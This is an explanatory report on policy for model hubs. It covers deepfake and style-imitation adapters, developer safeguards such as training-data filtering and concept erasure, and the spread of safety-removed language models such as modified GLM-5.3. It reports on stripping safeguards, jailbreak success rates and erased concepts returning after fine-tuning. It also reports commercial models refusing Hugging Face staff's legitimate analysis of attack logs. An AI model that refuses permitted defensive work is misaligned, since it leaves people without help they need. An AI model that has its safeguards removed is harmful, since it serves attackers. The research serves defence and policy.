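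An open-ended policy also creates uncertainty for people who make adapters. In an earlier licence announcement quoted by Digital Trends, Stability AI promised never to demand the deletion of images or fine-tuned models unless someone used them illegally or clearly broke its licence or policy. From 31 July 2025, someone who had trained an adapter on Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw sex between fictional adults could breach the policy without having changed anything.

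#### Enforcement against adapter makers

No developer appears to have publicly enforced a use restriction against an individual adapter maker. Stability AI threatens in its policy to suspend or end a violator's access to its products and services, but this would have little effect on someone who already has the weights. To sue, a developer would have to identify a pseudonymous hobbyist, and it would probably recover very little money.

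Courts have enforced open-source software licences. Jewitt and colleagues cite the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the court treated a licence's conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a French appeal court's 2024 award of substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange. Those cases concerned duties such as giving credit or sharing code. A developer who sued over an adapter would also have to show that copyright or contract law covers model weights in the way the licence relies on.

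The person shown in a sexual deepfake usually can't enforce the licence herself, because it is an agreement between the developer and the user. The licence helps her mainly because she can ask the developer to press the hub, which can be located and may want to keep its access to the developer's next model.

### Copyright claims over adapters

Artists have objected to style adapters since the first year of Stable Diffusion. *Invasive Diffusion* (2022), by the writer Andy Baio, describes how a student fine-tuned the model on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert without asking her. She found the result invasive and pointed out that clients such as Disney owned many of the pictures, so she couldn't have given permission even if he had asked. The student had trained a full model, but the same objection applies to a LoRA, which is easier to share.

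Changing a base model gives artists limited protection. Stable Diffusion 2 was much worse than its predecessor at imitating the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, whose name had been one of the most popular terms in prompts. In 2023, a user shared a LoRA on Civitai that restored the model's ability to imitate him.

Copyright generally protects individual works, not a style. An artist would therefore have to argue that the adapter's maker infringed by copying pictures for training, that the adapter stores parts of them, or that its output closely resembles a protected work. American courts have so far reached different conclusions about training. Jewitt and colleagues contrast a ruling against the legal-research company Ross Intelligence with one largely in favour of Meta. An adapter trained repeatedly on 30 pictures by one artist may reproduce them more closely than a base model trained on billions,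 which would strengthen the artist's case.

A hub can act before the courts settle this. It could remove an adapter that has a living artist's name in its title when the artist asks, while leaving adapters for general styles such as watercolour alone. Uploaders could rename the file and put it back, but it would no longer appear in searches for the artist or use the artist's reputation to attract users. Other users would lose little, since they could still describe the qualities they want in a prompt.

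Owners of fictional characters have a stronger legal position, because copyright can protect a character's appearance. In 2024 a court in Hangzhou, China, held an AI platform partly responsible for LoRAs of the superhero Ultraman that users had trained and shared there. The platform also let people generate pictures with the LoRAs. The court ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000.

In the United States, a host can avoid paying damages for its users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. This gives hubs a strong incentive to act on complaints about characters before a court decides whether the adapter infringes, though the uploader can dispute the removal. Civitai's review of 2024 doesn't list copyright separately among its reasons for removing models, so its figures don't show how often it acts on such complaints.

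The owner of a cartoon character can have a clearer legal route to getting an adapter removed than a woman whose face an adapter reproduces. Federal law lets her demand the removal of an intimate image, but not of the adapter. If she took the training photographs herself, she probably owns the copyright in them and could send the hub a copyright notice. She would have to argue that the adapter contains her photographs or unlawfully derives from them. That argument would fail if someone else took them.

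## What base-model developers can do before release

Base-model developers can act before any adapter exists, while a hub can examine an adapter only after someone has made it. Developers can remove sexual images, or images of children, from the training data. They can also erase a concept from the finished model, or train the model so that later fine-tuning on harmful pictures works badly. These measures limit which bodies and ages the model can draw. They do little to prevent the use of a victim's face, which comes from a likeness adapter or an uploaded photograph.

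### Stable Diffusion 2 and the return to older models

Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on loosely selected web images, some of them pornographic. For version 2, released in November 2022, it used an automatic rating to leave out images that looked like adult content. Many users rejected the new model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Filtering may not explain those complaints, because version 2 also had a new component for interpreting prompts.

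The same paper counted the fine-tuned models on Civitai for three generations of Stable Diffusion. The last column below is calculated from the paper's ratios of explicit models to other models.

| Base model | Sexual images in the training data | Models tagged as explicit | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | 37,075 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Mostly removed | 186 | about 930 |
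| SDXL | Probably | 19,015 | about 27,600 |

Stable Diffusion 2 has about 1/200 as many explicit models as the first version, mostly because few people adapted it for anything. It also has only about 1/80 as many other models. It has 186 explicit models and 930 others, whereas at the first version's ratio it would have about 456 explicit ones. The explicit share of all models therefore fell from 33% to 17%.

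Many people kept using the first version. In July 2023, Stability AI released SDXL. *Video Deepfake Abuse* infers from the rise in explicit use that the company had resumed training on sexual images, though SDXL's technical report gives no details on this.

### Removing pictures of children

A developer that wants to keep adult sexual content in its training data can remove depictions of children instead. Thorn recommends not including both in the same training set, because a model can combine them to produce sexual depictions of children. Mistral AI, for example, has committed to addressing the risk of having both in the training data for its image, video and audio generators.

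Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether this works. They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children from pictures, captions or both. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures with children, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. In a training set of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, it would miss

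2,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.061 ≈ 8.5 million

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on two public collections, with and without filtering. They couldn't lawfully test for CSAM, so they tried to generate a child wearing glasses and asked people to judge the results. If each prompt succeeds with probability r, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is the smallest n for which

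1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

For the filtered models, n was 12 with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger. An n of 12 means that a little over one attempt in five succeeded. Filtering raised the children's average apparent age from 7 or 8 to about 15, but brief fine-tuning removed most of that difference and brought n almost back to the unfiltered level. Filtering also did not significantly affect how well a model could learn a particular child's likeness.

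Even a perfect training-data filter would not have solved the problem, because fine-tuning can add what the filter removed. To simulate such a filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character, but after they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of it, 87 of 100 outputs showed it wearing glasses, as requested.

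Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. Their models were much smaller than commercial ones, and they acknowledge that glasses, which their experiments used in place of CSAM, are a simple stand-in. Their conclusion also concerns what a determined person can do, and few people took the trouble to restore what Stability AI had removed from Stable Diffusion 2, because the older model was still available.

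### Erasing a concept after training

Training a base model again is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to erase a concept from a finished one. A common method relies on the way image generators estimate the noise in a picture. Let ε(c) be the original model's estimate when the prompt names the unwanted concept, and ε(∅) its estimate for an empty prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture. The developer trains the model to respond to the concept's prompt with

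ε* = ε(∅) − λ[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

where λ sets the strength. A prompt for the concept now pushes the picture away from it. Other methods weaken the links between words and parts of the picture, or calculate a change to certain weights directly.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether erasure survives fine-tuning. They used seven methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each resulting model on four pictures of a dog. Even this unrelated training made every model more likely to draw a gun. The table shows how often attempts to generate a gun succeeded for four of the methods. The harder test used prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

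| Erasure method | Basic test, before and after the dog | Harder test, before and after the dog |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2%, then 24% | 20%, then 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 0%, then 14% | 10%, then 48% |
| ResAlign | 4%, then 8% | 36%, then 56% |
| SHACE | 0%, then 6% | 10%, then 16% |

When the researchers used a LoRA to teach the model the dog, ESD's success rate reached only 6% on the basic test but 60% on the harder one. On a third test, which also used adversarial prompts, ESD's rate improved after the first kind of fine-tuning, falling from 47% to 24%.

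SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, avoids changing the parts of the model that stay most stable during ordinary fine-tuning, because later training tends to pull those parts back towards their original behaviour. Leaving randomly chosen parts unchanged instead worked about as well on the basic test (4% after the dog) but much worse on the harder one (42%).

A hub therefore can't assume that a concept erased from a model stays erased once users have merged harmless adapters into it. Deliberate retraining is a greater problem, because people make explicit adapters that way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no such method, including theirs, can guarantee protection against it.

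### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive retraining. ResAlign, for instance, simulates later fine-tuning while it erases a concept, though its protection weakened on both tests in the table.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, combine two training goals. One disrupts the model's internal representation of a harmful concept, to leave later training with little to build on. The other preserves its performance on safe pictures. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the treated models resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images but could still learn from harmless ones. (A step is one update of the weights.)

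This approach addresses adapters most directly, because it aims to make harmful ones hard to train without hindering ordinary ones. But the 2,500-step figure reflects only the researchers' own attacks, and a more persistent attacker may succeed. Developers also can't add the protection to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Stronger results with language models

The best evidence that filtering can withstand fine-tuning comes from language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could be misused for weapons. A word list flagged documents with two or more suspicious terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training.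 Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, which took 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't weaken the filtered models' resistance either, and they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

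The reason for this success may apply to images too. A model that never learned something has no hidden ability for fine-tuning to revive, whereas erasure may only suppress an ability. But filtering will probably achieve less in image models, because the explicit pictures an attacker would need for fine-tuning are free and plentiful. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training text, and they note that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity datasets and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make.

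They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Nudity doesn't fit neatly into either category. A few hundred pictures can teach a model what something looks like, as the Pokémon test showed, while a subject such as virology consists of thousands of separate facts.

Language models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information in a document the user supplies. Image-editing models have a similar weakness, because the user's photograph supplies the victim's face and much of the body.

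### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

*Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs' paper on its FLUX.2 models, is the fullest public account from the maker of an open image editor. The company filtered several kinds of nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data and removed known CSAM with help from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). It had joined the IWF in March 2025 to get access to the charity's detection tools, according to the IWF's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). Black Forest Labs then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress abusive results from written prompts and uploaded pictures.

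Black Forest Labs hired an outside company, Cinder, to test its five FLUX.2 models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including requests to undress someone in a photograph, and human labellers judged the results. The models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models. Fine-tuning had reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions.

These are relative figures, and the company's chart compares each model with the worst one tested instead of giving failure rates. If an early version had failed half the tests, a reduction of 77% to 98% would leave a failure rate between 1% and 11.5%. More seriously, Cinder didn't test the models with adapters or after other fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make harmful adapters harder to train, but it has no measurement to support this.

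Black Forest Labs has been less specific about its other models. The model card that NVIDIA hosts for FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier editor, describes similar filtering and fine-tuning. The company's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law required for FLUX 3, describes more than a billion training images as "safety-filtered" but gives no figures on what was removed. In October the company released a smaller open model that generates and edits images and can combine up to ten reference pictures (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). The release includes a version meant for fine-tuning, so testing it with adapters would be especially useful.

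Makers of open video models have disclosed even less. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined ten popular model families and asked every developer for details. Alibaba's report on its Wan models had one sentence about filtering sexual content. The makers of CogVideoX replied briefly that they had filtered their data and tested for explicit content. The developers of Cosmos had published tests for sexual content. None of the ten reported testing a model after fine-tuning.

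Alibaba filtered Wan's data, but Wan still accounted for 62% of the search results for explicit video models on Civitai and an archive of its files, compared with 41% of the results for other video models. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to misuse. Independent tests, like the one AI Forensics ran on image editors, are more informative.

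### Protective changes to personal photographs

People can also try to make their own photographs useless for training. Protective software makes small changes to the pixels so that a model trained on the pictures learns the person's face badly. Roughly, for a photograph x, it looks for a change δ that

maximises the training error on x + δ, while keeping every pixel of δ below a set limit

Limiting the size of the change keeps it hard for people to notice. Qiwei and colleagues cite a 2023 defence of this kind by Van Le and colleagues, which disrupts a model's ability to learn one person's features.

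In 2024 Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested several such tools, including the one by Van Le's group, and found that people could get around all of them with little effort. They studied the imitation of artists' styles, not sexual images, but the protections work on the same principle in both cases.

Better protection software would still leave practical problems. Most people already have enough unprotected pictures online to train a likeness adapter, including some that friends posted. Nobody can update the copies that strangers have saved, so protection applied today would have to work against future models. The software also doesn't stop image editors, which don't need to learn the face. People might reasonably use it as an extra precaution, but a hub shouldn't expect potential victims to rely on it.

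### Costs for lawful users

Users have long suspected that image models need nude images in their training data to learn anatomy. After Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users posted pictures of badly distorted bodies and blamed the removal of nudity from the training data. The explanation is plausible, but the model differed from its predecessors in many other ways.

Creţu and colleagues measured, under controlled conditions, the side effects of removing images of children from training data. Overall picture quality hardly changed, but the prompt "mother" produced older women, and one filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures contained children and had been removed. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others. A developer should therefore test related subjects separately, since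 an average score can hide such losses.

Filtering out nudity also removes lawful uses, such as nude art and some medical illustration. With an open model, an artist can use an adapter to restore some of what is missing, but so can someone who wants to make NCII. Adapters therefore reduce both the filter's harm to lawful uses and its protection against NCII.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

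Older models limit what developers can achieve now. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that filtering is not universal and that many unfiltered models remain readily available. For example, dark-web offenders still preferred Stable Diffusion 1.5 two years after its filtered successor was released.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that restraint still has some value. It draws a comparison with online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. Determined users could still find the material, but casual users often gave up. The comparison is imperfect, because a few search engines handle most searches, while anyone can host a copy of a base model. It is more convincing for NCII made by teenagers with little technical skill, who may not bother to look for another model.

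Developers can still limit how much abusers benefit from better models by making new releases hard to misuse. If all the best new models are hard to misuse, people who want to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) must accept the poorer quality of old models or do extra work. They can choose another model if only one of several equally good ones is restricted.

A single developer's safeguards probably prevent the most misuse when the model is an image editor. Many people who misuse editors just upload a photograph and type a request, without fine-tuning anything, so even safeguards that an adapter could undo would stop many of them. One developer's safeguards do little to stop people who train or download explicit adapters unless its competitors adopt similar ones.

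The law could encourage developers to take precautions before release. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make deepfakes. Hubs also have some influence, since they choose which base models to run in their own generators. Before accepting a new model, a hub could ask its developer for test results from before and after fine-tuning, using a harmless concept as a stand-in for the prohibited one.

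## Modified language models and their adapters

People mostly make adapters for language models to handle a task, imitate a style or play a character. A company might train one to sort customer complaints, and a hobbyist might train one to talk like a ship's captain. The main worry for a hub is the safety-removed model, which someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Developers train language models to refuse requests for things like ransomware, but this training works by changing the weights, so anyone who can download the weights can undo it.

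Removing an open model's protections can be cheap and fast. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200 in 2024. By May 2026, software on GitHub could remove protections in as little as a few minutes, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

Many files that remove a model's safety training are full models, so a rule that covers only adapters would miss them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories (pages with files) on Hugging Face related to removing safety training. Of these, 3,471 held original models with safety training removed, and 8,164 held compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. Another 547 were merges of several models, and 178 were datasets. The study didn't count adapters separately, though some people use them to remove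 refusals. A hub's rule should cover any file that removes a model's refusals, whether a full model, a compressed copy, a merge or an adapter.

Someone could also train a text adapter on a real person's messages or posts to imitate their writing. No published count of such adapters seems to exist, nor any documented case of abuse involving one. Sokhansanj lists fraud by imitating relatives among the crimes that language models can assist, but such fraud doesn't require an adapter. In the nearest case on a hub, Hugging Face removed audio models that imitated the Chinese president's singing. 404 Media reported that the co-founder who removed one of them also cited the terms of the underlying software, which he said ruled out political uses. A hub that writes a consent rule for faces could easily extend it to voices and writing, but it would have much less evidence about how often the rule would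 apply to them.

### How many safety-removed models there are

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means that a model's refusals have been removed. These were about 0.2% of the roughly 3 million models on the site. Researchers have found more by searching more widely.

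| Study | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories of text-generating models that matched any of 18 search terms | To 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models that a program identified from a small set of known examples | To 2025 | about 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with one of a few labels | July 2026 | more than 6,500 |

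The totals differ mostly because the studies counted different things, so the newest total being the smallest doesn't mean the number has fallen. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original safety-removed models a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", which also appear on pages for models that still refuse requests. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates and removed 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human labels, so the error rate in the remaining 12,360 is unknown. 10a Labs attributes the figure of 11,000 to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

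In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of providers had over 60% of the downloads. As with image adapters, download counts are a weak measure of use. Hugging Face doesn't publish them by user, so someone who rents a new cloud machine every day may add a download each time. Some repositories also hide their download counts.

### What an "uncensored" label proves

The label is usually accurate about refusals. Sokhansanj gave 20 modified models unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. On average they complied with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. But a model that complies may not give useful answers. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as models with 70 billion, though smaller models generally contain less knowledge. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough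 to run on a laptop or a gaming graphics card. Any total count of modified models therefore combines a few very capable models with thousands of weak ones.

The label also gives little information about how people use a model. 10a Labs searched public code on GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended models with their safeguards removed. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. Ninety-two applications were for sexual role-play or stories. The study classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous.

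That 25% doesn't measure the share of users who are criminals. The definition of malicious was broad enough to include content that exploits the lack of refusals, as well as hacking and fraud. The figure also covers only code that people chose to publish, and a careful criminal wouldn't publish theirs.

An older study, *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), traced some malicious services built on language models to two uncensored models that anyone could download from Hugging Face. At that time, however, the downloadable models wrote worse malicious code and phishing emails than two of OpenAI's older models, which the services also used.

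### What GLM-5.3 changed

That disadvantage has shrunk. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion weights. The company released the weights after two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its MIT licence lets people modify and share the model freely.

On 29 September, researchers at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

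Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives more figures from the study. In a test using known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, managed 56. The researchers also made a safety-removed version of GLM-5.3 for about $4,400, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Their version refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of GLM-5.3's release.

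As Vonk points out, Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. But government evaluators also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most cyber-capable open model so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a similar gap for the previous generation. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open models matched closed ones from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

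These tests measure what the model can do, but there is less evidence of what people have done with it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is somewhat reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. The model also needs data-centre hardware, which an attacker would at least have to rent.

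### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's policy, as ConductAtlas recorded it, forbids "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code". Neither clause mentions models whose safeguards have been removed. A separate clause lets the company act case by case on other machine-learning content, but ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets out no criteria or process.

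In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that had its safeguards removed and was advertised in its title for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's tests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed that in tests it had produced working keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types, and working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

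A hub could apply the same kinds of test to language models as to image adapters, but the tests would fail on different cases. A test of purpose fits the word "designed" in Hugging Face's policy. It clearly covers a model that its makers promote with examples of ransomware, so leaving that model up looks like a failure of enforcement. The test is harder to apply to the phrase "offensive security", because companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. It is also of almost no use for a general model without refusals, because the maker can truthfully say that the model has no particular purpose.

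Judging a model by its presentation is quicker, since a moderator only has to read the title and description. This approach would explain the October decision fairly well, because the removed model's name stated its use and the name of the account's other version didn't. But the two files may behave almost identically, and the uploader can repost the removed one under a title that doesn't mention its use.

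A capability test would judge a model by what it can do, regardless of its title. But the original GLM-5.3 would also fail the test, since its refusals are so easy to get around, and removing it would take away a general model that many people use for ordinary programming. Testing only for refusals would instead flag a small role-play model that could barely write a working program.

Combining the two would work better. A hub could forbid safety-removed versions only of base models that can build attacks on their own, and be more lenient with versions of weaker models. It wouldn't have to test every upload for hacking ability, because government institutes already test the leading base models, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that a modified version keeps most of the original's ability. The hub would have to choose and defend a threshold for hacking ability, and set separate thresholds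 for other dangers, such as biological weapons, where removing refusals from a model that never learned the material (as in *Deep Ignorance*) exposes little dangerous knowledge.

### The dispute over whether hubs should host them

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a collection of such models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers that different from offering the result to everybody. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called the models "certainly problematic". 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, because developers lose control of a model once they release it.

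In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of models with their safeguards removed. One of them, Andy Ogles, found it frightening how readily available the software was, according to WYSU.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, regards them as censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but he has a stake in the matter and Stokel-Walker's article gives no figures to support him. Woodward grants that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate weaknesses.

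Hugging Face has its own experience of models that refuse too much. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some of its internal systems. Its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). Attack logs contain malicious commands, so a request to explain one can look like a request for help with an attack. The staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3 (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026).

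This is good evidence that over-refusal can hurt defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for hosting models with their safeguards removed, because the staff used the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, with its refusals in place. An open model that refuses less often, or a commercial service that verifies security staff, would have met the same need.

Another reason scientists want these models is to learn how refusals work and how to make them harder to remove. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi would like researchers to explore a middle course between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions.

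Hubs can make misuse less convenient, even if they can't make it impossible. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments put their effort into better computer security, which is worthwhile whatever hubs do. The case for hubs to act is stronger when the base model is more capable. Removing a modified version of a small chatbot would prevent little harm, and users who want uninhibited fiction would lose something. If a model can attack a browser by itself, public download adds little for most researchers and defenders, because they could get access through an identity check.

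### Gates, labels, ranking and removal

Gated access is the nearest thing hubs have to such a check. On Hugging Face, users must log in and accept conditions before downloading a gated model. The uploader decides whether to add a gate and whom to let through. The second safety-removed GLM-5.3 from the account in the October case had a gate, but a person planning a crime would accept the conditions too. Gates leave a record of who downloaded the file, which may deter a few people. But they can fail once someone reposts the model, because the copy doesn't necessarily require a login, as Sokhansanj notes.

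Stricter access controls can work when nobody receives the weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A hub could similarly use its own computers to run a model with its safeguards removed for verified researchers. It would have to pay for verification and computing, and it would see work that some defenders would prefer to keep private.

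Labelling a model takes almost no effort. A company choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot needs to know if a model won't refuse anything, and a moderator or researcher can find labelled models with a simple search. But labels also help people who redistribute these models. One account in 10a Labs' study picked out models with such words in their descriptions and published 936 compressed copies. If a hub deleted every labelled model, uploaders would soon stop using the label, so a labelling requirement works best when honest uploaders lose little by complying.

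Hubs can also leave safety-removed models out of trending lists and rank them lower in search results. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this works. 10a Labs has indirect evidence that convenience matters. New applications using these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the jump in the number of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that downloads and runs a model with one command, though this is only a correlation. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. These shares suggest that ranking the models lower in Hugging Face's search results would not affect many developers, because they get their models elsewhere.

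Removing models has the most direct effect, but copies limit that effect. Other people's accounts held about 1,800 compressed copies of one maker's 192 originals, so deleting the originals would have left an average of more than nine copies of each. Hugging Face has since removed the account with the 936 copies. 10a Labs believes more copies of those models are still in circulation but doesn't say how many. It also hasn't measured whether people used safety-removed models less after the account was removed.

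A better place to act may be the few accounts that publish most of the compressed copies. In the same data, more than a thousand accounts made safety-removed models, but three produced 52% of the compressed copies. A hub could ask the owners of such accounts to skip models it has restricted, and check that they do. Suspending the accounts would be too broad, since one of the three had published more than 26,000 models, of which the study counted only 364 as copies of safety-removed ones. The hub would also have to trace existing copies through their base-model entries or their weights, because compression changes the file and its hash.

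None of these controls affects a seller who never shares the weights, because a hub has no file to remove. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that made its own version of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed and charges customers to use it over the internet. But the company has a name, customers and a way to take payment, so a regulator would find it much more easily than the anonymous uploader of a free copy.
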